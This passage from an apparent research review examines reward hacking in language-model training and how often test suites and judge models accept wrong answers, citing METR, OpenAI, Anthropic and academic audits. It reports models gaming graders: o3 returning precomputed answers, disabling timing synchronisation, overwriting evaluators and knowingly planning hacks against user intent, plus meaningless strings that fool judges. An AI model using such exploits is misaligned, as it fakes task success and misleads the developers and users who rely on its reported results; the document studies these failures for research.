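The overall rates combine a few tasks where METR often found hacking with many where it found none. All eight HCAST cases came from 24 runs on two kinds of task, and METR found no hacking in the other 1,063 runs. All the RE-Bench cases came from three tasks, and METR found none in the 55 runs on other tasks. METR left out one RE-Bench task because it couldn't decide what counted as reward hacking there. Pooling both collections gives 47 cases in 1,215 runs, or 3.9 percent, but that figure would change with the mix of tasks.

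METR suggests that o3 hacked more often on RE-Bench because it could see the entire scoring function. Visible scoring code makes a bypass easier to write and may also lead the model to consider one. This fits the idea that a loophole's effect depends on whether the model can reach it. But RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of visible code.

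METR also searched the two collections differently. On RE-Bench, it first looked for suspiciously high scores and then read every run on the three tasks where it had found hacking. On HCAST, where many scores are only pass or fail, another model flagged suspicious runs and people reviewed them. When METR tried both methods on an older model's RE-Bench runs, the search for high scores caught three cases and the flagging model caught four, which made five different cases in total. METR therefore warns that its counts may be far too low. But even if the flagging model missed half the cases on HCAST, the rate there would be only about 1.5 percent.

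Many of o3's exploits were specific to a single task. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor, and the grader compared the program's output with a precomputed answer. o3's code searched the running program for that answer and returned it instead of doing the calculation. The code also disabled the synchronization that the timer needed, so the work appeared to take almost no time. On Optimize LLM Foundry, o3 computed the answer in advance and stored it, which made the script appear very fast.

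Other exploits could carry over to different tasks. In one run, o3 returned an object that counted as equal to anything, as in the documents described above. In another, it replaced the evaluator with a function that always recorded success. Repairing one task removes an exploit specific to that task, but these exploits would still work wherever the grader makes the same kind of comparison or lets submitted code replace the evaluator.

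METR's percentages count attempts, many of which failed. On the Rust task, they include runs where o3 looked for stored answers that didn't exist. The 43 percent for that task is therefore not the share of wrong answers that the grader accepted, and it can't be used as *a* in the formula.

o3 could often tell that its plan wasn't what the user wanted. METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the graphics-processor task followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Changing the instructions for Optimize LLM Foundry had little effect. METR ran the task 20 times with each prompt and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to reward hack. The rate was 80 percent both with the original prompt and when METR told it not to cheat, and 95 percent when METR asked for methods the designer had likely intended. It was 70 percent when the prompt forbade reward hacking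 by name, and also when it described the work as helping Alzheimer's research. With so few runs, differences of two or three may be chance. The high rates on this task still make misunderstanding an unlikely explanation, and they show that o3 distinguished what scores well from what the user wants, as the threshold argument requires.

METR observed similar behavior in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes another METR case, in which o1-preview had to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. After several failures, it copied the reference model and added random noise to the weights to simulate fine-tuning. According to the article, nearly all its examples involve models with extensive reinforcement learning. That fits METR's explanation, but confirming it would require the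 developers' private training data.

### Which reports can test the argument

Exploits that work on every task can test premise 2, because their value to the model can be large even if the grader is accurate on ordinary programs. OpenAI's case and Jose and Stastny's experiment both involve such exploits, but neither is a full test. OpenAI's grader would also need a measured error rate on ordinary programs, and Jose and Stastny deliberately made their tests wrong, so their grader's errors were not rare.

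According to premise 3, small loopholes lead to little gaming or to late gaming, but none of the year's main reports provides the evidence to test this. The loopholes in OpenAI's training environments were large, and Anthropic's November study used vulnerable environments and gave the model a head start. Anthropic doesn't state on how many tasks special-casing would have worked, so the Claude rates lack a denominator. METR reports the number of runs for each task but doesn't know how many of the other tasks had an exploit that o3 missed, and its evaluations involved no reward. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) shows that agents were still hard-coding answers to tests in September 2026, but not how small a loophole is enough to start this behavior.

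The low rates of exploit use in Anthropic's second training environment and on HCAST would support the error-rate argument only if exploits were available on many more tasks than the models used them on, and the figures needed to check this are missing.

| Report | Model and setting | Exploit | Reported use | Size of the loophole: stated, inferable or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agentic coding after training | Special-casing, edited tests | Occasional, mostly after failed attempts | Unknown |
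| OpenAI, March 2025 | Reasoning model in training | Early exit, skipped tests | Occurred in production training | Inferable: every task with the same testing software |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 system card | Three Claude models in two training environments | Special-casing and similar hacks | 13–54% in one, 2–4% in the other | Unknown |
| METR, June 2025 | o3, evaluation | Mostly tied to single tasks | 30% on RE-Bench, 0.7% on HCAST | Unknown for both collections |
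| Anthropic, November 2025 | Pretrained model in training, with knowledge of exploits supplied | Exploits of vulnerable coding environments | Learned to cheat | Inferable: large, because the environments were vulnerable |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in training, with hints | Early exit, special-casing | About 100% in runs that learned to hack | Stated: all 103 problems |
| Khalifa and colleagues | o4-mini, no training | Rewritten test, altered puzzle | 1.2% of 15,599 accepted attempts | Stated: every puzzle |

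## How often test suites and model judges accept wrong answers

The 2025 reports rarely state how many tasks an exploit would have worked on. Researchers can estimate this without training a model by submitting wrong answers to a grader and counting how many it accepts.

In such an audit, the researcher runs the deployed grader and a stricter one on the same answers and counts the disagreements. An answer that passes only the deployed grader is probably a false positive, and one that passes only the stricter grader is probably a false negative. According to Gupta and Joshi, the original MBPP tests accept 15.3 percent of the programs that a much larger set of tests rejects, but on inspection only about half of the programs accepted this way are wrong.

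A grader's measured error rate also depends on who wrote the wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge model, working without reference answers, that accepted 32 percent of wrong answers at first and 83 percent once a stronger model was writing them, with no change to the judge. An auditor who tests a grader on a model's ordinary attempts learns how often the grader errs on the work it currently receives. To learn how much a model could gain by gaming the grader, the auditor has to collect answers written to fool it.

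### Attacks on software-repair tasks

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model reads a report of the problem and writes a patch, a set of changes to the project's code. The grader then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Each problem comes with a gold patch, the fix that the project adopted.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, attacked 49 of these tasks, all from two of the twelve projects. Rajan showed Claude Sonnet 4 the problem report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, and asked for patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. One patch set the encrypted connection variables only for the exact file names in the test.

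The attacker got patches past the tests on 14 of the 49 tasks. The first version of the audit counted all 14 as wrong answers, which gave the 28.5 percent figure that Gupta and Joshi cite. Rajan compared the patches with the gold patches, by reading the changed lines and running both on the same inputs, and found that the attacker had reproduced the real fix on three tasks. The corrected figure is 11 tasks, or 22.4 percent.

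Rajan then repeated the attack with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the excerpt from the gold patch and three times without it.

| Attacker | Tasks with an accepted patch that behaves differently from the gold patch | Tasks where the difference appears on an input the report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown the excerpt | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown the excerpt | 57.8% | 21.8% |
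| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the excerpt | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in all three rows, so one suite can have a rate of 8 percent or 58 percent depending on the attacker and on what counts as wrong. The right-hand column is safer to rely on, because a patch that differs from the gold patch only on some unrelated input may be a valid alternative. The attacker in the last row most resembles a model in training, which wouldn't see the gold patch, but that attacker still saw the tests and was told to cheat.

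Without the excerpt, 28 of the attacker's 91 passing patches reproduced the gold patch, which favors the error-rate argument. Rajan's explanation is that when a fix is small, the shortest patch that passes the tests is the fix itself, although the attacker may also have memorized some of these well-known solutions. When the fix is small, a model looking for the easiest way to pass would often write the correct fix.

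The existence of an exploit also doesn't show that models use it. Across 134 public submissions to the benchmark, pass rates were 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of the same difficulty. But the gap was almost as large, 27.1 points, for tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could pass by any means, including an honest fix. Most of the gap therefore reflects how easy the tasks are to pass, and Rajan finds only modest evidence that weak tests add to it.

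The sample from R2E-Gym, a collection built for training, is very small, with 16 usable tasks. The attacker found exploits on two to four of them. The exact number is uncertain because Rajan hadn't stored the complete files for two of the four and couldn't check them.

### Wrong patches among accepted work

Rajan also examined patches that had been used as training data. The developers of SWE-agent-LM-32B, a software repair model, had fine-tuned it on 5,016 recorded attempts, which they kept because the patches passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the patches that differed from the known fix, and 19.4 percent of them gave a different result from that fix on inputs described in the problem report.

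Many of those differences were harmless, such as a change in the order of the output. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed them and judged 60 of the 873 patches wrong (6.9 percent). Including a second model's verdicts gives a range of 6.4 to 10.5 percent. No person labeled any of the cases. Some of the wrong patches were clearly special-cased to the tests. For example, one checked for the random numbers used in the tests and returned answers from a stored table. Using the same method, Rajan found that 5.4 percent of a set of R2E-Gym attempts were wrong, as were 2.3 percent of a set released by Nvidia.

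These percentages are shares of accepted patches. Calculating a false-positive rate would also require the number of wrong patches that the tests rejected, and the developers had filtered those out. If a model fails often, even a strict test suite can leave many wrong patches among the accepted ones.

The choice of stricter grader can matter even more than the choice of answers. On DeepSWE, a newer benchmark of programming tasks, Rajan compared 1,344 passing patches by the five highest-scoring models with the reference solutions. Of these, 542 (40 percent) behaved differently from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions. After several rounds of review by models, Rajan counted only 12 patches (0.9 percent) as definitely wrong, and describes that rate as a lower bound. A rival audit called TestJack, which writes new tests for each passing attempt, rejected 43.5 percent of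 the DeepSWE attempts it examined. The true rate is probably between the two audits' figures, but they are too far apart to settle whether the errors are rare.

### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a higher figure for SWE-bench Verified, but for the opposite error. OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4 percent:

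- in 35.5 percent, the tests demand a particular implementation that the report doesn't specify;
- in 18.8 percent, the tests check for functions that the report doesn't ask for;
- the remaining 5.1 percent have other flaws.

In one example, the tests import a function named get_annotation. The problem report never mentions that name, so a correct patch that gives the function another name fails.

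The two main flaws cause false negatives, which is likely in a sample of problems that a model kept failing. Weak tests make a problem easier to pass, so problems with weak tests were less likely to be in OpenAI's sample. For the same reason, the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 of the 138 problems audited, or 16 percent of all 500, and OpenAI didn't audit the other 362.

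OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks (27.4 percent), and software engineers found 249 (34.1 percent) in a separate review. Most had overly strict tests or incomplete or misleading instructions, which can make correct work fail. Only one category, tests that check too little of the requested feature, lets wrong work pass. It was the main problem on 4.1 percent of tasks in the agents' review and 9.4 percent in the engineers'.

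The reviewers behind those lower figures judged the tests without trying to beat them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) later revised hundreds of the benchmark's tasks. When Rajan used Sonnet 5.5 to attack 100 tasks from the revised version, it found a confirmed hack on 23, a higher share of weak tasks than either review had found before the revision. One accepted patch was supposed to rewrite search queries, but it consisted of a table with the 16 queries in the tests.

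False negatives are also common in training tasks. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, another training collection. For each suspicious test, a coding agent wrote a patch that followed the instructions but differed from the gold patch in the detail at issue, and ran the tests on it. According to the audit, the tests reject at least one correct patch on 1,091 tasks (48 percent). Like Rajan's main figure, this is the share of tasks where someone could find an error, so most correct patches on those tasks may still pass.

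These errors belong in the term *s·f* of the earlier formula. They can also encourage gaming, because a model that can run the tests may special-case them when a correct patch fails, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on the faulty integral task.

### Judges that are accurate on ordinary answers

Developers can check answers to mathematics problems with fixed rules or with a judge model. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 8,000 answers from four collections of problems. GPT-4o supplied the reference labels, and it agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 1,000 answers.

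About 99 percent or more of the answers that the rule-based checkers accepted were correct, a share called precision. But on average the checkers accepted only 86 percent of the correct answers. They often rejected the rest because the notation differed from the reference, for example 45° instead of π/4.

A checker's false-positive rate can be higher than its precision suggests. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, and a checker accepts 792 of those and 8 of the wrong ones. Its precision is 99 percent, but its false-positive rate is 8 percent, because it accepted 8 of the 100 wrong answers. Precision looks best when the model rarely makes mistakes, but an audit then contains few wrong answers to test the checker on.

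Huang and colleagues added a judge model to recheck the answers the rules had rejected and recover the correct ones. They fine-tuned one such judge, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, which Lyu and colleagues later fooled with a lone brace. Fine-tuning raised its precision on the rejected answers from 0.68 to 0.73, and the share of correct answers it recovered from 49 to 62 percent. But the fine-tuned judge also accepted a wrong answer with a misleading preface, such as an assurance that the answer is correct, on 35 percent of problems, up from 21.7 percent before fine-tuning.

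When Huang and colleagues trained a model against this judge, the reward matched GPT-4o's verdicts for about 450 iterations. Then the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's scores diverged and eventually fell. The model had begun submitting single symbols or long stretches of gibberish. This didn't happen with the judge's original version, although it also accepted meaningless symbols on 23.6 percent of problems. Huang and colleagues suspect the model being trained wasn't strong enough to exploit it. xVerify-3B-Ia, a judge that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, accepted very few of the trick answers, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's during training.

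*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the largest audit of meaningless answers, also began with a collapsed training run. The researchers were using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large open model, to grade answers against a reference. The model in training stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge consistently accepted. The researchers then tested a range of judges with ten meaningless strings, including a colon, a full stop and a blank space, on five sets of questions. They measured each judge's accuracy on ordinary answers with VerifyBench, a public test set labeled by people.

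| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Acceptance of the ten strings, average | Acceptance of one string on one question set, highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The judges' accuracies are within about three points of one another, but the average rate at which they accept meaningless strings ranges from almost zero to 80 percent. Qwen2.5-72B agreed well with human graders, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, a model that answered every question with "Thought process:" would still have earned 90.9 percent of the available reward from this judge.

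Accuracy scores don't reveal this weakness because models seldom submit a lone colon when they are trying to solve a problem. The last row of the table shows that a developer can remove it easily. Zhao and colleagues trained Master-RM-7B on 160,000 graded answers plus 20,000 opening sentences marked as wrong. The model is about as accurate as Qwen2.5-72B and accepts almost none of the strings, even though its training data excluded those strings.

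How often a judge accepts wrong answers also depends on its prompt. Huang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted meaningless symbols on only 0.4 percent of problems. The difference probably comes from the prompt. They generally gave judges without special training the reference and the submitted answer but not the question, and told them to reject nonsense. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from their own prompt, average acceptance fell from 87.6 percent to zero on GSM8K, but only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent on a set of more open-ended questions. An audit of a judge therefore applies to the combination of model and prompt that was tested.

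### Exploits of the scoring software

The most extreme results come from attacks on the software around the tests. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built to exploit the scoring of eight well-known benchmarks for AI agents. The agent scored 100 percent or nearly that on six of them, about 98 percent on GAIA and 73 percent on OSWorld, without solving any tasks. The researchers attribute this to poor isolation between the agent and the system that scored it.

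In the earlier formula, *a* is close to 1 on most of these benchmarks, whatever their error rate on honest work. But the researchers deliberately looked for exploits, so their scores don't indicate how often a model would find one in training.

A model can earn a reward in an unintended way and still give a correct answer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* mentions a frontier model that copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. After the developers blocked its access, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The copied patches were correct, so they would have passed stricter tests too.

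Cheating doesn't always earn near-perfect scores. Rajan tested the graders in Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific results such as fitted parameters. An agent had up to an hour per task to fool the grader without reading the tests or tampering with the scoring, and it failed on all 61 tasks it finished. But when Rajan deliberately corrupted correct results, the graders on 5 of 40 tasks accepted some of the corrupted versions. The agent had attempted four of those five tasks and missed the weakness each time.

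### Which error rates are small

The audits measure different things, and some of their results don't match any of the four meanings of "error rate" set out earlier.

| What the audit measures | Grader and source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs misgraded | Six judges on ordinary answers, Zhao and colleagues | 4.3–7.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | Original MBPP tests, Gupta and Joshi | 15.3%, about half of them really wrong |
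| Tasks with an accepted wrong answer | SWE-bench Verified under attack, Rajan | 22.4–57.8%; 8.2–21.8% by the stricter count |
| Tasks with an accepted wrong answer | SWE-bench Pro, judged by reviewers, OpenAI | 4.1–9.4% |
| Acceptance of a particular exploit | Six judges, single strings, Zhao and colleagues | 0–95.1% |
| Acceptance of a particular exploit | Eight agent benchmarks, Buntz | 73–100% |
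| Accepted answers that are wrong | Three sets of software-repair training data, Rajan | 2.3–6.9% |
| Accepted answers that are wrong | Rule-based mathematics checkers, Huang and colleagues | About 1% or less |
| Tasks that reject correct work | 138 often-failed problems, OpenAI | At least 59.4%, including other flaws |

The low error rates mostly come from answers by models that were trying to solve the task, or at least had not been told to cheat. A developer who checks a sample of current work will usually see similar rates, which make premise 2 of the error-rate argument look plausible. Error rates on particular exploits are sometimes low too, as with Master-RM-7B, but ordinary accuracy does not distinguish that judge from Qwen2.5-72B.

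## Random grading errors and repeatable ones

How a grader's errors affect a model trained on them depends largely on whether the errors are random or repeatable, so counting them isn't enough to predict the effect. A random error occurs by chance, regardless of the answer's content, so a wrong answer that passes once may fail the next time. A repeatable error recurs whenever the same kind of answer appears, as when a judge model accepts any answer that consists only of a colon. The error-rate argument works well for random errors, even at rates far above one or two percent, but badly for some repeatable ones.

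### Why a model can learn from a noisy grader

Suppose that a faulty grader, with probability p, reverses every reward in a group of rollouts, so that each 1 becomes a 0 and each 0 becomes a 1. A rollout's reward r becomes 1 − r and the group's mean m becomes 1 − m, while the standard deviation s stays the same. The rollout's advantage is then

((1 − r) − (1 − m)) / s = −(r − m) / s = −A

The rollout therefore gets its proper advantage A with probability 1 − p, and the exact opposite with probability p. On average it gets

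(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

If the grader reverses 20 percent of groups, the average advantage is 0.6 times the correct one. In the earlier example of eight rollouts with one success, the successful rollout gets 1.59 on average instead of 2.65, and each of the others gets −0.23 instead of −0.38. Training still favors the successful rollout, but less strongly. At p = 0.5 the average advantage is zero, and above that training favors the failed rollouts.

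Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) give this derivation in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* and state its limits. The derivation describes the average for one fixed group. It ignores clipping (GRPO's cap on how far an update can shift the model) and any part of the reward that the errors don't affect, such as a penalty for bad formatting.

Random errors can also strike single answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give a formula for this case. Let R be the reward an answer deserves, either 1 or 0. If the grader accepts a share FP of wrong answers and rejects a share FN of correct ones, whatever the answers say, the average reward is

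(1 − FP − FN)R + FP

With FP at 10 percent and FN at 20 percent, a correct answer gets an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one gets 0.1. GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean, which cancels the constant FP, so the model learns from the gap of 0.7. A developer who knows both rates can also correct for them by subtracting FP from each reward and dividing by the gap. A pass then counts as 1.29 and a failure as −0.14, so the average reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones.

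### When noise only slows training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, build a theory of training around the same gap, which they call J. It equals the true-positive rate, the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, minus the false-positive rate. They treat the model as choosing among a few ways of answering each task. In the simplest version there is one right way and one wrong way, and the probability w of the wrong one changes as

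dw/dt = −η · (J / s) · w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. In words: the sign of J decides whether wrong answers become rarer or more common, and its size affects only how fast this happens. When J is positive, wrong answers die out. When it is zero, training has no direction, and when it is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

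If grading errors are random, a correct answer earns more on average than a wrong one whenever J is positive, and no kind of wrong answer earns more than any other, so the model has no loophole to exploit.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the test results at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

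| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change fits the theory, but the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, too early to show whether noisy training would catch up with clean training. The two settings with J = 0.3 also gave different results. One possible reason is that s in the equation depends on how often the grader accepts an answer. At the model's starting accuracy, s is about 0.19 when the grader makes only false-negative errors and about 0.44 when it makes only false-positive errors, so false positives slow learning more.

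Noise can lower the final accuracy too. Many developers add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, and Rad and colleagues calculate that training then settles on a mixture of right and wrong answers whose proportions depend on J. Some models also tolerate less noise than the theory predicts. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 76 percent on a mathematics benchmark when trained without noise and 72 percent when the grader reversed the rewards on 40 percent of questions. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

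Plesner and colleagues tested the reversal of whole groups on MBPP. They trained Qwen3 8B, another open model, on 374 exercises and evaluated it on 90 others by the share of tests its programs passed. Each time an exercise came up, the software decided again whether to reverse the group. The model trained without noise averaged 0.890 over two late evaluations. With up to 20 percent noise, the average stayed within 1 percentage point of that. It fell by 1.4 points at 25 percent noise and 2.0 points at 30 percent. Losses grew quickly beyond that, and the best scores fell by about 8 points at 40 percent noise and 30 points at 50 percent.

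These figures come from three to six runs per setting, and the uncertainty is larger than the losses at low noise. At 20 percent noise, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 10 percent noise, reversing the grades of single rollouts lowered the best score by 3.6 points, compared with 0.9 for reversing whole groups. This is probably because noise applied to whole groups either keeps or inverts the ranking of rollouts within each group, while single reversals scramble it.

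Plesner and colleagues warn that their controlled experiments don't model persistent blind spots in a grader. They also replaced the tests with judge models that predicted whether each test would pass, which brings in any blind spots the judges have. With a larger judge, the trained model's best score was 0.871. With a smaller one, the score peaked at 0.704 after about 40 steps and then declined, while the judge's rewards kept rising. They did only one run per judge and didn't identify a particular exploit.

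### Errors that follow the problem or the format

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the claim that training tolerates errors well. They object that random flips are unrealistic because graders usually follow fixed rules and return the same verdict on the same answer. They instead studied wrong reference answers, which make the grader accept the same wrong answer every time a problem appears.

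Earlier researchers had reported that models learn nearly as well from entirely wrong reference answers as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked a dataset from that work and removed 16.4 percent of it because they found that the supposedly wrong answers were correct or that the checking had other faults. That left 12,769 problems, each with a wrong answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B as its reference answer. When they trained the same model on these problems, its accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than after training on clean data, and no better than that of a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. Training with random numbers as reference answers made the model less accurate than it was before training.

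When 10 percent of the reference answers were wrong, the loss was 1.5 points, so "destructive" is a strong word for the effect of low error rates. The loss rose to 9.8 points when all the answers were wrong. A low error rate did little harm, as the error-rate argument would suggest. One likely reason is that each wrong reference answer earns the model reward on only one problem. A model that learns to answer 17 where the reference answer is wrongly 17 can't earn rewards on other problems that way, although it might learn more from errors shared across many tasks.

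Mistakes by human annotators can do more harm because they may be much more common. Zhu and Kang checked 600 exercises in which a model translates a question into a database query and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original versions gave accuracy 5 to 12 points lower than training on the corrected ones.

Cai and colleagues obtained a worse result with errors that depended on the answer's format. Their grader accepted 20 percent of wrong answers, and rejected 5 percent of correct answers in some formats and 45 percent in others. J was therefore positive for every format, at either 0.75 or 0.35. Yet the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 20.3 percent before training to 17.6 percent after. With either of two corrections for the error rates, the score rose above 31 percent. A positive J does not guarantee improvement when errors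 depend on the answer, though this result comes from one model and an artificial error pattern.

### Planting errors that a model can trigger

None of these experiments gave the model a simple trick that would work on every task, but Egashira and colleagues did by planting errors in an otherwise perfect grader. The model had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, for example 481.869 + 519.413 + 776.7711 − 734.133. A program can check such sums exactly and generate as many new ones as needed, so the researchers could measure the true accuracy and the false-positive rate throughout training.

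They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, with four rollouts on each of 64 problems per step. Besides random flips, they planted several repeatable errors:

- rejecting correct answers that contained a common formatting mark, or those that lacked it;
- accepting wrong answers that were close to the correct one;
- accepting any answer that contained a chosen word, either "Certainly" or "python".

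The table gives the share of new problems that each model solved on the first attempt, according to the perfect grader.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, depending on sampling settings | 20.6–53.3% | 16.2–28.3% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
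| Rejects correct answers with the formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues describe three outcomes. In a *delay*, accuracy lags behind clean training but reaches a similar level. In a *plateau*, accuracy improves and then stalls at a lower level. In a *collapse*, accuracy eventually falls, sometimes almost to zero.

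Random errors and repeatable false negatives mostly delayed learning. A model can avoid a repeatable false negative by changing how it presents a correct answer. In an extreme test, the grader rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct work. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both could then keep improving at arithmetic.

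Accepting near misses caused a plateau. The false-positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50, so the grader was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models still gave. Almost all rollouts then earned the same reward, and GRPO had little training signal.

The two words led to different results because the models learned the behavior that usually accompanies each word. With "Certainly", they opened with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic, so accuracy reached a plateau. With "python", they wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output. The grader rewarded this every time, and accuracy collapsed. In one example, the model answered −33.054 when the correct result was 79.637.

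Egashira and colleagues stress that complete collapse can occur even when the initial false-positive rate is very low. Both words worked on every problem, so a large reward was available from the start, contrary to premise 2.

A grader with a lower error rate can do more harm. For a correct answer of 100, a tolerance of 10 percent accepts anything from 90 to 110. Egashira and colleagues cut such regions in half, so that the grader accepted errors on only one side, such as 100 to 110. The smaller region lies inside the larger one, so its initial false-positive rate was lower. Yet the results were worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the one-sided region pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

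These are planted errors on a single arithmetic task, and real graders may have several interacting faults. But the pattern held over three repetitions with different random seeds and in a shorter experiment with a larger model, a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

### Which repeatable errors take hold

Egashira and colleagues propose two predictors of what a planted error will do. One is the trigger's propensity, or initial frequency. The other, called conditional advantage, measures whether the trigger tends to accompany good answers:

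C = the average of A* over all rollouts that contain the trigger

Here A* is the advantage that a perfect grader would give. C is positive if answers with the trigger are better than the model's other attempts at the same problem, and negative if they are worse.

To test the predictors, they ran about 60 training runs, each with a different three-token phrase as the trigger. The untrained model used each phrase in 5 to 15 percent of its answers. Four of the runs show the pattern:

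| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 | Plateau |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 | Plateau |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | Collapse |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Close to clean training |

With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was about half as common, and it died out. Rarer phrases generally died out when they appeared with poor answers, but they could spread along with the correct method when they appeared with good ones.

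The failure of "let me verify" is good evidence for premise 3, that small incentives produce little gaming. About 15 of the 256 rollouts in the first step would have contained the phrase, and the grader rewarded all of them, yet the model learned arithmetic instead. Egashira and colleagues explain that correct work didn't reinforce the phrase, but this is only a partial explanation because the faulty grader did reinforce it. Roughly a fifth of all rollouts were correct from the start, so honest work was more common than the phrase and may have improved faster for that reason. The phrase was rarer than the other triggers but still appeared in 6 percent of answers, so these runs provide little evidence about exploits that turn up once in thousands of attempts.

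When Egashira and colleagues used "python" with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, the model never wrote the word and trained normally. The same grader fault ruined training for two other models.

Some triggers are hard to produce even after a model has come across them. In another experiment, the grader accepted any wrong answer whose length fell within a certain range, but the models had trouble hitting that range on purpose. In most settings the false-positive rate stayed below 0.3, and the grading error only delayed learning.

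### Why the same error rate can be harmless or ruinous

Suppose two graders each accept 2 percent of an untrained model's wrong answers. One accepts them at random, while the other accepts every answer containing a certain phrase, which appears in 2 percent of the wrong ones. An audit before training would find the same false-positive rate for both.

Suppose the model solves 60 percent of its tasks and adds the phrase to its answers on the rest. The random grader still accepts 2 percent of these failures, so the model gains nothing by adding the phrase. In the earlier formula, *a* and *h* are both 0.02 and cancel out. With the other grader, *a* is 1, and the extra reward is 0.4 × 0.98, or about 0.39.

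Training can teach a model to trigger repeatable grading errors but not random ones. When a wrong answer with the phrase earns a reward, the update makes such answers more likely, and the next one passes too. When the random grader passes a wrong answer, the update also makes that answer more likely. But similar answers pass no more often than any other wrong answer, so later updates tend to undo the change.

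Many grading errors are neither fully random nor fully repeatable. Egashira and colleagues tested such errors by making their triggers work only some of the time. When "python" worked 80 percent of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50 percent, the models stopped exploiting the word and learned almost as well as with a perfect grader. Once a model can solve more than half of its problems, solving them earns more reward than using a trigger that works half the time.

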